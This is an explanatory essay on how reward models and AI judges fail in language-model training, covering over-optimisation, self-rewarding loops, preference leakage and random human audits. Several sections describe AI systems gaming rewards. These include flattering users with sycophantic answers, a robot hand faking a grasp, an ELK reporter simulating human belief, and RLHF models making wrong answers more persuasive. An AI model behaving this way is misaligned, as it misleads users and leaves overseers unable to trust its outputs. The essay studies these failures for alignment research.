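RLHF can work very well. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a 2022 result in which raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a model with 175 billion parameters but without comparable training. But raters never see most of the answers that shape the policy. For those answers, the reward model's score stands as the verdict, as the program's score did for most applicants to St George's.

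### Picking the best of 100

Suppose a reward model's score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This reward model is fairly good, since it ranks two random answers correctly 75% of the time.

A developer samples 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.5. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes about half of that score, or 1.8. A developer who could see quality directly would have picked an answer with a quality of about 2.5.

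The reward model has not changed, and its average error on ordinary answers is still zero. Its error on the winning answer is large because the developer chose that answer partly because the error raised its score. Scoring the answer again won't help, since the model will make the same error each time.

In this example, selecting from more answers still improves the answer chosen, even though its score overstates its quality by more. The best of 10,000 answers scores about 5.4 and has a quality of about 2.7. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the general rule that, when errors are independent and normally distributed, the share of the gain in score that reflects better quality equals the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score.

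Quality falls only if the error is related to what the optimisation changes. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Suppose all the answers in the training data have 300 words or fewer, and up to this length each extra 100 words improves an answer by one point. Beyond 300 words, each extra 100 words makes it one point worse. A reward model could learn "one point per 100 words" and have no error on a test set drawn from the same answers. It would then give 6 points to a 600-word answer that deserves 0. Gao and colleagues had seen policies produce very long answers where a short one would have been better.

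A held-out test set misses this, as it misses label leakage, because it contains none of the policy's later answers.

### How quality changes as the score rises

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of many answers, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90% of those labels, keeping the rest for testing. They then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

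The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-*N*, the gain in true score followed

gain = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the reward model (this *β* is unrelated to the one in the penalty). The gain is largest at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using data up to the best of 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

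Best-of-*N* drifts slowly. By this formula, if quality peaked at the best of 100, the developer would lose the whole gain only at the best of about 5 million. Reinforcement learning can go much further because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Its formula has *β* log *d* in place of *βd*, but the curve also rises and then falls.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did barely better than chance. The penalty for drift made the policy stop earlier on the same curve but didn't improve the quality it reached at a given amount of drift, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings.

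These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and asked how much the number of comparisons matters. They conclude that the achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted drift. A developer who allows more drift than log *M* supports risks optimising the errors. The formula also implies that extra comparisons soon bring little. Going from 600 to 300,000, the range they tested, raises √log *M* by only about 40%.

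The curve fitted well for three sizes of reward model, and nearly as well when random noise had changed about a third of the labels. The curve's exact shape is uncertain, because plain log *M* fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to choosing among independent draws from a bell curve with noisy feedback, which is close to the best-of-100 example.

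True quality doesn't always rise and then fall as a model is optimised against a reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that scored every answer five points too high would still rank them perfectly, so optimising against it would do no harm. It also summarises a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and others, in which true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

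In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model for legal reasoning, and its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points while its training reward climbed. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only four changed the other way. Its answers grew by an average of 86 words, with more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy fell early in training, from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, when the measured drift was still below 0.01. Low measured drift therefore does not guarantee that quality is holding up.

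Sometimes the weakness is very specific. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy's answers contained more and more apologies until training collapsed.

### Flattery and other shortcuts

Anyone who reads a few of the apologising policy's answers will see the problem. A shortcut that raters take themselves is harder to notice, because the raters like the answers it produces.

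Flattery is the best-studied case. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model endorses a user's false belief instead of correcting it. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one in 60% of pairs, and the starting policy agrees with the user 20% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry the agreeing answer gets a lead of about 0.4. If we ignore all other differences between answers, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5 to the power *β*:

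| Weight of the penalty (1/*β*) | Share of answers that agree with the user |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

The raters' preference stayed the same, and the reward model copied it exactly. But optimizing for the highest score turns a moderate preference into almost a rule, as in the case of the judges who rejected 60% of one group and 40% of another.

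Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a mistaken user. They took factual questions and either added a user's wrong suggestion or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

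They then ran best-of-*N* with a different model. As *N* grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and decreased on the others. A developer can therefore predict the direction of the change by comparing average rewards beforehand. This prediction is less reliable under very strong optimisation, when a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can outweigh the average.

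The experiment measured reward models, not raters, so it doesn't show how much of the models' leaning came from people. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's false belief. If shared false beliefs are common, bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They offer this as a conjecture, which developers could test by having the prompt's author and a stranger rate the same answers.

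Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy that subtracts just enough reward from answers that agree with the user to prevent training from making the policy more sycophantic. This requires software that recognises agreement with a false belief, and the policy may learn to evade that software too, perhaps by endorsing the belief through selective framing.

Raters also take shortcuts because they can't see everything. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated flat images of a simulated robot hand's movements to train it to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the viewer, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Casper and colleagues also cite a study in which evaluators with no time limit still missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

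### When the policy outgrows its labels

A preference label can stay correct but become less useful as the policy changes. If a rater preferred answer *a* to answer *b* last year, that is still evidence about those two texts, but it is weak evidence about the policy's current answers if they no longer resemble either one. This is performative feedback, in which optimisation changes the policy's answers and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate.

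Other labels describe the model's own behaviour, and these can become false. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) includes a figure about this, which needs some explanation.

The researchers wanted a language model that could report on its own misbehaviour, so they gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, the "observer", which answers questions about what the model does in its normal role as an assistant. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the training labels by looking at the original assistant's answers. The labels described behaviour rather than human preferences, and came in two kinds. For behaviour prediction, the observer saw a user's request and had to predict something about the assistant's answer. For what the paper calls oversight labels, the researchers secretly told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had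 to describe the resulting answer.

The observer and the assistant share the same weights, so training one also changes the other. The researchers added a training step to hold the assistant's behaviour steady. Afterwards they had the retrained assistant answer 120 of the training prompts five more times each, and checked the old labels against the new answers. Only 34% of the oversight labels still applied, compared with 70% of the behaviour-prediction labels.

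Some of the two-thirds of oversight labels that failed would have failed even if the assistant hadn't been retrained, because language models give different answers each time. The paper doesn't compare the labels with fresh answers from the original assistant, so we can't tell how many failed because of retraining. The two figures probably differ partly because an oversight label described a single answer, whereas Haiku wrote the behaviour-prediction labels after seeing five. Many of the remaining labels also seem to have applied in part. The paper separately reports that oversight labels failed on 16% of answers of normal length and 48% of short ones.

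There was some drift, though, as the median answer to the oversight prompts shrank from 462 words to 314. Yet the observer detected misbehaviour in the new assistant nearly as well as in the old one, with an average AUROC of 0.899 compared with 0.907. The observer had evidently learned something more general than the individual labels.

For preference labels, the usual remedy is to collect comparisons of the current policy's answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If a developer splits the same total drift *d* into *k* rounds, with fresh labels in each, the final quality rises by *βd* log *k*. Going from one round to two gains as much as going from eight to sixteen. The estimate assumes that the constants stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. *Reward Hacking in the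 Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that in experiments by Wolf and others, retraining on updated feedback slowed over-optimisation, but each round helped less than the last.

New comparisons from raters correct a reward model that no longer predicts their preferences accurately, but if the raters prefer flattery, the new comparisons will still reflect that preference.

### Reporting what is true or what a person would believe

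Raters who like flattery could at least look up the facts, but an AI system may know things that its overseers can't find out. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has studied this problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain it using an imaginary building, the SmartVault, where an AI system guards a diamond.

The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the system picks actions whose video should score well. Some of these plans may be too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, so that the video would look perfect.

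To predict that video correctly, the system must somehow represent the fact that the camera will be looking at a picture. The developers would therefore like to train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases that people have labelled. Two very different reporters could result:

- The **direct translator** works out what the system knows about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
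- The **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

In the notation used earlier, the direct translator outputs *y* and the human simulator outputs *h*. The developers want the direct translator, but their labels are examples of *h*.

Suppose the developers label 1,000 cases and a good fake fools the labellers in 10 of them. The direct translator answers all 1,000 correctly but matches only 990 labels. The human simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours it. If the developers somehow remove the 10 bad cases, both reporters match every remaining label, so the data favours neither. Adding harder cases increases the human simulator's advantage, because people are fooled more often by them.

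Labellers' random mistakes favour neither reporter, because neither can predict them. But a convincing fake fools nearly everyone who watches the video, so adding labellers and taking a majority vote won't remove the error.

The argument doesn't prove that training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter a learning algorithm would find when both fit the data. They look for any plausible situation in which a training method would fail, and if they find one, they don't count the method as a solution. Some of the proposals they considered try to make human simulation harder or less rewarding, for example by rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the system's internal state, since a human simulator needs only the video. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample: the reporter could use the internal state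 as a source of random numbers to choose among the beliefs a person might hold after seeing the video. Its answers would then depend on the internal state without reporting anything in it.

A reward model trained on overseers' ratings is built to simulate their judgment. This does little harm while overseers can recognise a good answer. Once the policy can do things overseers can't check, a convincing fake gets as much reward as a real success.

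### Does training for approval produce convincing mistakes?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this with real people. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Both tasks had known right answers, which the researchers used only for checking.

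For the story questions, the researchers trained one policy against a general reward model, based on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and another against a reward model trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments. For programs, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who mostly wrote a few simple tests.

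Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. Correctness barely improved after training, but approval did:

| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
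| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more plausible evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed more of the evaluators' tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness instead, the models did become more accurate and their mistakes fooled people far less often.

A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. The reward models for the story questions weren't given the story. The policy was given so little of it that, by the critics' estimate, 86–88% of examples lacked enough information to find the answer. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the easiest way to gain reward was to make its answers sound convincing. About a third of the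 programming problems were also cut short.

The critics repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full stories and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from restoring the missing text. However, even with the shortened stories, the score no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, so the original effect also depended on the choice of model or on other details. They tested only this setting and didn't repeat the human evaluations, so we don't know whether people would have found the corrected model's remaining mistakes more convincing.

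Given the critique, the original study is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. But it still shows that when the judge can't check the facts, training can make wrong answers more persuasive to people as well as to the reward model. A developer might create that situation by mistake, as happened here, but it also arises whenever a task is too hard or too long for the rater. The critics accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in production systems optimised for user feedback, which they distinguish from the paid annotators' feedback in standard RLHF.

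### Reward models in 2026

Developers still use the basic method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the same process of sampling answers, scoring them with a reward model and penalizing drift. It cautions that a high reward-model score is not enough, and recommends testing the finished system with human judgments not used in training, adversarial prompts and safety tests. The story experiment suggests that those human judges should have the full source material and enough time to read it.

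Developers also use reward models after training, to choose the best of several answers. For mathematics and programming, they can often avoid predicting human verdicts, because a proof checker or a set of tests can score the result directly. A policy can exploit weak tests too, as the programming experiment showed, but the developer can then add a better test without changing anyone's opinion. Most writing and advice can't be tested this way, so developers still need judgments of it, which they increasingly get from another AI model.

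## What happens when AI verdicts replace human labels in AI training?

A reward model can only learn from human comparisons if people keep making them. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) argues for a substitute because expert labels for coding and mathematics are slow and expensive to collect, and they go out of date as models improve. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) adds that human ability may limit what a model can learn from human labels. An AI judge is cheaper and faster, and it can label the policy's newest answers as soon as they exist. But where people struggle to judge answers, they will also struggle to check the AI judge.

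### From written principles to self-made labels

An early approach kept the reward model but changed who labels its training data. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write principles for good answers. A language model uses these to criticise and revise answers, and its feedback replaces human comparisons in training the reward model. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Harrison Lee and others in which this kind of training, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, did about as well as RLHF. A page of principles is much quicker to write than thousands of labels, but a model then has to interpret the principles in cases their writers never considered, like the toy car in Hart's park.

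Yuan and colleagues dropped the separate reward model. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate an answer. A model had written these evaluations, but the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers in the same order as people had. They then ran two rounds of the following loop:

1. A fixed model writes new requests, imitating human-written ones.
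2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model scores every answer out of five against a written rubric. It does this three times, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The researchers pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and train the model to make the first more likely and the second less likely.

GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of its previous version. After the first round, the model won 55.5% of comparisons and lost 11.7%, and the second round brought a similar gain. Three of the researchers also compared answers to 50 requests without knowing which model had written them, and they too tended to prefer the newer versions.

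The model also became a better judge. Its agreement with human rankings it had not seen rose from 65.1% to 81.7%. But about four-fifths of that improvement came from evaluation examples that people had ranked, which had raised agreement to 78.7% before the loop began. The loop also more than doubled the length of the answers, which may have led GPT-4 to rate them more highly. It brought little or no improvement in mathematics.

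*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a loop that also trains the model to judge. A smaller model, Llama 3 8B, wrote seven answers to each request and scored each answer 11 times. The researchers picked the answer whose scores varied most, and the same model, acting as a "meta-judge", compared its own evaluations of that answer and chose the better ones. The researchers then trained the model to produce evaluations more like those. To keep answers short, they also preferred the shortest answer among those with nearly the top score.

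After four rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%, as judged by GPT-4 and adjusted for length. Without the meta-judge, it reached 35.5%. But the meta-judge soon developed a bias toward higher scores. It chose the evaluation with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. The average score the model gave a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from excellent ones. The model's agreement with human rankings improved in the early rounds, but the gain didn't last.

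Wang and colleagues found a way to make labels that don't depend on the model's opinion of an answer:

1. Take a real user's request and have a language model answer it.
2. Have the model write a similar but different request, and a good answer to that one.
3. Label the first answer as better for the original request, since the second answers a different question.
4. Have the judge in training compare the two answers 15 times, writing out its reasoning. Keep one evaluation that agrees with the label, and discard the pair if none does.
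5. Train the judge on these evaluations, then repeat step 4 with the improved judge.

The judge can be wrong on this test because the label comes from how the researchers made the pair. But the label only indicates which answer fits the request better, and that answer may still contain mistakes.

### What a score of 88.3 measures

After five rounds, Wang and colleagues' judge improved from 75.4 to 88.3 on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models and AI judges. Each item is a request with two answers, one of which the benchmark's builders marked as better, and the score is the percentage of items on which the judge picks that answer. The builders took many of the pairs from earlier test sets, and the answers include some written by people and some by language models.

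| RewardBench category | Llama 3 70B before training | After five rounds | Reward model trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.6 | 96.6 | 91.3 |
| Chat Hard | 58.9 | 84.2 | 80.3 |
| Safety | 69.2 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| Reasoning | 78.5 | 81.0 | 90.7 |
| Overall | 75.4 | 88.3 | 88.8 |

The judge nearly matched a reward model built on the same Llama model with about 10,000 human-labelled examples. It remained almost ten points behind in reasoning, even though all its training requests came from a reasoning category. Its largest gain was in Chat Hard, which includes many pairs where the worse answer responds to a similar but different request. Wang and colleagues made the judge's training pairs in almost the same way, so some of that gain may come from practice on this type of pair.

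The judge improved by 13 points on RewardBench, but by less when tested against people's own comparisons. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations, its agreement with people rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%, and on another set, HelpSteer2, from 65.5% to 71.0%. The judge did get better without human preference labels, but the RewardBench gain overstates how much closer it came to human judgment.

The benchmark's successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), differs from the original in two ways, according to its own comparison with earlier tests. It uses human-written requests that had not appeared in other benchmarks, and it asks models to choose among more than two answers. These changes make the test harder to prepare for and more like best-of-*N*.

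A reward model's benchmark score may be a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how three benchmarks ranked reward models with how well those models worked in use. Even for the best benchmark, the rank correlation was only 0.26 for best-of-*N* and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. These values are consistent with a ranking of just six reward models, so they are rough. But we would expect over-optimisation to produce a weak correlation, because a benchmark with a fixed set of answers can't reveal it.

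### Where human judgment still enters

None of these methods removes people completely. The underlying models learned from human text, and people wrote the rubrics and principles. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a starting model that is "already reasonably aligned to human (or legal/policy) preferences".

| Method | Human judgment fixed in advance | What labels a new case |
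|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Written principles | An AI model's reading of the principles |
| Self-rewarding | Human-written answers, human rankings and a rubric | The model's own scores |
| Meta-rewarding | A model already tuned to follow instructions, human rankings and a rubric | The model's own scores, and its comparisons of its own evaluations |
| Self-taught evaluators | A model already tuned to follow instructions, and real users' requests | Which request the answer was written for |

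The last column matters most for correcting mistakes. In self-rewarding and meta-rewarding, the model produces every new label, so if its rubric-based scores favour long answers, no later label will correct that. The problem is similar to that of the school whose model marked every essay and therefore had zero error against its own marks, but milder, because the model can still give a low score to an answer it has just written. Wang and colleagues' labels are based partly on something other than the judge's opinion, but this only catches answers to the wrong question.

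The final test can also serve as an anchor, as long as it doesn't repeat the judge's mistakes. Both Yuan and colleagues and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* relied heavily on GPT-4 for their final tests. GPT-4 took no part in the training loops, but it may share the trained models' bias toward long answers.

### Judges that favour related models

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that are related to the model that wrote the training data. Developers often have a strong model write examples for a weaker "student" and then use the same model, or a close relative, to judge the student's answers. The student picks up a style that the judge tends to score highly. This differs from label leakage, which reveals verdicts to the student.

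Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 requests. They trained a copy of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge contests between these students. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's in 62% of contests, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student in only 38%. GPT-4o's figure is 24% above the two judges' average of 50%. The researchers calculate the same percentage for Gemini's judgment of its own student, then average the two percentages to get the pair's preference leakage score.

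The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The score compares judges with each other, so a result near zero could mean either that GPT-4o and Llama were both fair or that they had the same bias.

The bias was smaller when the judge was less closely related to the model that wrote the data. It fell to 8.9% when the two were different models from the same series, and to 2.8% when the judge came from an older series. It also depended on what the student learned from. When the large models only compared the student's answers, as in AI feedback, instead of writing answers for it to imitate, the bias was 5.2%. So the highest figures don't apply directly to AI feedback.

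Language models also tend to favour their own writing, and earlier research by Panickssery and others linked this to their ability to recognise it. Li and colleagues' judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students wrote an answer 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges therefore probably responded partly to style, without identifying the author.

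Bias was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and other subjective tasks, where developers most need a judge. In a separate test on human-labelled comparisons, GPT-4's mistakes favoured its students by 17.8 percentage points. Changing the prompt to counter the bias didn't help, but adjusting the scores using a separate set of cases cut the gap to 7.3 points. Developers need some human verdicts to detect a bias like this, even if an AI judge reduces how many they need.

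### Training on a majority vote

A model can supply its own labels for problems with short answers, without grading any writing. It answers the same problem several times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) calls this self-rewarded training.

A vote can be more accurate than a single answer because it removes noise, as Goldberg's equations did for clinicians. If a model is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are spread over many different answers, a large vote will nearly always pick the right one. But if the model gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the vote will usually pick that answer.

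He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that match the majority, and *w* the weight of the penalty for drift. If training fully optimised the reward from one vote, the share would become

*p* e^(1/*w*) / (*p* e^(1/*w*) + 1 − *p*)

With *w* = 1, a share of 40% becomes 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves only part of this distance at each step, but in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the majority is right, so the model approaches complete certainty in an answer, right or wrong, as long as that answer keeps winning the vote.

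The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority-vote training worked as well as training on the correct answers. Later, the model's answers became more consistent but less accurate. Four other rewards based on the model's own confidence also failed eventually. Some led to very short answers and others to repetitive text. Even with the most stable settings the researchers found, majority-vote training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

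*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained on science problems. It worked out the right mass of sugar for one problem and the right formula for another, but gave "0" as its final answer to both. It received the full reward because all its attempts ended in 0.

Collapse depended on the number of problems. He and colleagues saw none in 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but it occurred consistently with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on a simplified model in which every problem has two possible answers. Training pushes each problem towards the answer the model currently prefers. All the problems also share a parameter that shifts them towards the same answer, much like a general habit of answering 0. With *N* problems, each gets only 1/*N* of the training, so the model takes longer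 to settle on separate answers. The shared parameter collects pushes from every problem, so it doesn't slow down. Collapse occurs above roughly this many problems:

*N* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*λ*²*G*)

Here *δ* is the size of the initial imbalance between the two answers, *λ* is how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem, and *G* is larger when the model starts out less certain. Doubling *λ* cuts the critical number to about a quarter. Ding also trained a small neural network, in which removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory was much worse at predicting individual runs of that network, where it was right no more often than if it had predicted collapse every time.

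### Why wrong votes can still help

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) best explains why majority-vote training works at first. Each training step combines many problems into one change to the model. Wrong votes on different problems push the model in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while the pushes from correct answers partly line up.

They measured this on five models by comparing the direction of the majority-vote update with the direction that the correct answers would give. A value of 1 means the same direction, and after they corrected for sampling noise, all five models were at 1 within the margin of error. They also tried other labels on one of the models:

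| Source of the labels | Share of wrong labels | Agreement with the correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct answers with random labels flipped | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct answers with labels flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct answers with more labels flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

The value slightly above 1 is due to sampling error. With the same share of wrong labels, random mistakes did no measurable harm to the direction, while mistakes that followed a common rule ruined it. For an institution that uses an AI judge, whether the judge's mistakes have something in common therefore matters more than how often it is wrong.

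In 20 steps of training, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's single answers on a mathematics test rose by 23.7 percentage points with majority votes as labels and by 26.2 points with correct answers as labels. The accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority-vote labels, compared with 84.5% with correct answers. So training on majority votes mostly taught the model to give its usual best answer more reliably. Among the hardest test problems, it also corrected 13 of the 66 majority answers that were initially wrong, although the model had not trained on those problems.

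These results are consistent with the later collapse, because 20 steps may be too few for small shared errors to build up. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors already accumulated slightly faster over nine consecutive steps than independent errors would.

Changes to the procedure can make training more stable. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a method that also uses rephrased versions of each question kept its votes accurate, while ordinary majority voting declined sharply. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) reports that a policy exploited a fixed AI judge, and that retraining the judge on either real or self-generated data reduced the problem. Neither change would necessarily correct a misconception that the model holds regardless of how the question is worded.

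The study by He and colleagues excluded AI judges that grade open-ended answers, so its results don't show that the self-rewarding models would have collapsed. Yuan and colleagues ran two rounds, which is too few to tell what would have happened after 20.

### Labels from proofs, tests and later events

Developers can avoid many of these problems when something other than a verdict, such as a proof checker or a set of tests, can show whether an answer is right. A few numerical calculations can also expose a wrong integral. He and colleagues point out that the reliability of these checks doesn't change as the model improves, whereas a label based on the model's own confidence changes with the model.

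A model can sometimes check its own answers during training if checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues tested this on puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, where an answer is easy to check. The accuracy of the model's checks fell at first as training exploited their weaknesses, then recovered, while the share of puzzles it actually solved kept rising. For a model already tuned to follow instructions, that share rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

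Later events can also serve as labels. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about events in the news. The model saw only articles published before a cutoff date and gave a probability *p* that the event would happen. Its reward was

*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% earns −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. On average, the best strategy is to report the true probability, so the model gains nothing by sounding more certain than it should.

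Training reduced the model's average squared error (its Brier score) by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179, on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. The trained model also beat an untrained model with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211. The improvement is large, although the model started out barely better than answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.250.

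This method also relies on an AI verdict, because another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later news reports and decided whether each event had happened. It used evidence that the forecaster couldn't have seen. It also never saw the forecasts, so the forecaster couldn't influence its verdicts. But the researchers discarded events that it couldn't settle confidently, which makes these selective labels. The method may work less well on events that leave an unclear record.

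Many judgments cannot be checked against a later event, such as whether an essay deserved a B or an A, whether a reply to a grieving person was kind enough, or how to divide an inheritance fairly. Other decisions can be checked only decades later, or only by knowing what would have happened under an option nobody took. Even a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as written, so people still have to decide whether the statement means what they intended.

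Some later events, like arrests, are themselves human verdicts. Turtel and colleagues mention court decisions as a possible source of labels, but a model trained on those decisions would also learn the judges' mistakes.

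## Can randomly sampled human verdicts keep the predictor accurate?

When no proof checker, test or later event can show whether a verdict was right, an institution has to keep asking people to judge cases. It can't ask them about every case without giving up the savings from automation, and the cases that a model escalates or that people appeal aren't representative of the rest. A random sample avoids this bias, but it may be too small to catch the errors that matter, and it can reveal only errors that its reviewers can recognise.

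### The human in the counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the SmartVault example, proposed a scheme that needs very few human verdicts. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, one of his essays, a system does the following each time it needs a decision:

1. It flips a biased coin that rarely lands heads. Christiano's illustrative chance is 0.001%, or once in 100,000 decisions.
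2. On heads, it gives a person the relevant context and asks for a verdict, which may arrive long after the decision. On tails, it asks nobody.
3. In both cases, it predicts the verdict that the person would eventually give if the coin landed heads.
4. In both cases, it acts on that prediction.

The human verdicts become training data for the predictor. Christiano calls this counterfactual oversight. Under it, nearly every decision follows the predictor's estimate of what a human would have said if asked.

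Even when the machine consults a person, it acts on the prediction without waiting for their verdict. The person can therefore spend hours on a decision that the machine made in seconds, and the model learns to predict careful verdicts instead of hurried ones. One person could oversee thousands of machines by reviewing a few decisions a day.

Christiano gives two reasons to keep some chance of consulting a human: someone the system consults very rarely will forget what the job is, and the predictor needs examples of human verdicts. But a good predictor may not need many. For example, anyone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to dropping them.

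Even with an excellent predictor, the system will still fail wherever the human would have failed.

### Why the selection comes after the answer

Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, another of Christiano's essays, starts with two familiar problems with training a model once and then deploying it: the cases change over time, and the model may rely on accidental patterns in the training data. Under counterfactual oversight, any live case can become a training case, and the system selects which ones only after the model has answered. Christiano argues that if the model can't predict which cases will be selected, there is a "formal guarantee" that audited cases don't noticeably differ from the others.

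The guarantee follows from independence. If the draw has nothing to do with the case or the model's output, then

P(*f* ≠ *h* | audited) = P(*f* ≠ *h* | not audited)

where *h* for an unaudited case is the verdict that the person would have given. Suppose a school instead audits only the essays that students hand in on Mondays. The developer then trains only on Monday's essays, and the model may do worse on the rest of the week's without anyone finding out. Random selection also removes the kind of label leakage that inflated the court predictors' scores, because the model has to answer before any judge has touched the file.

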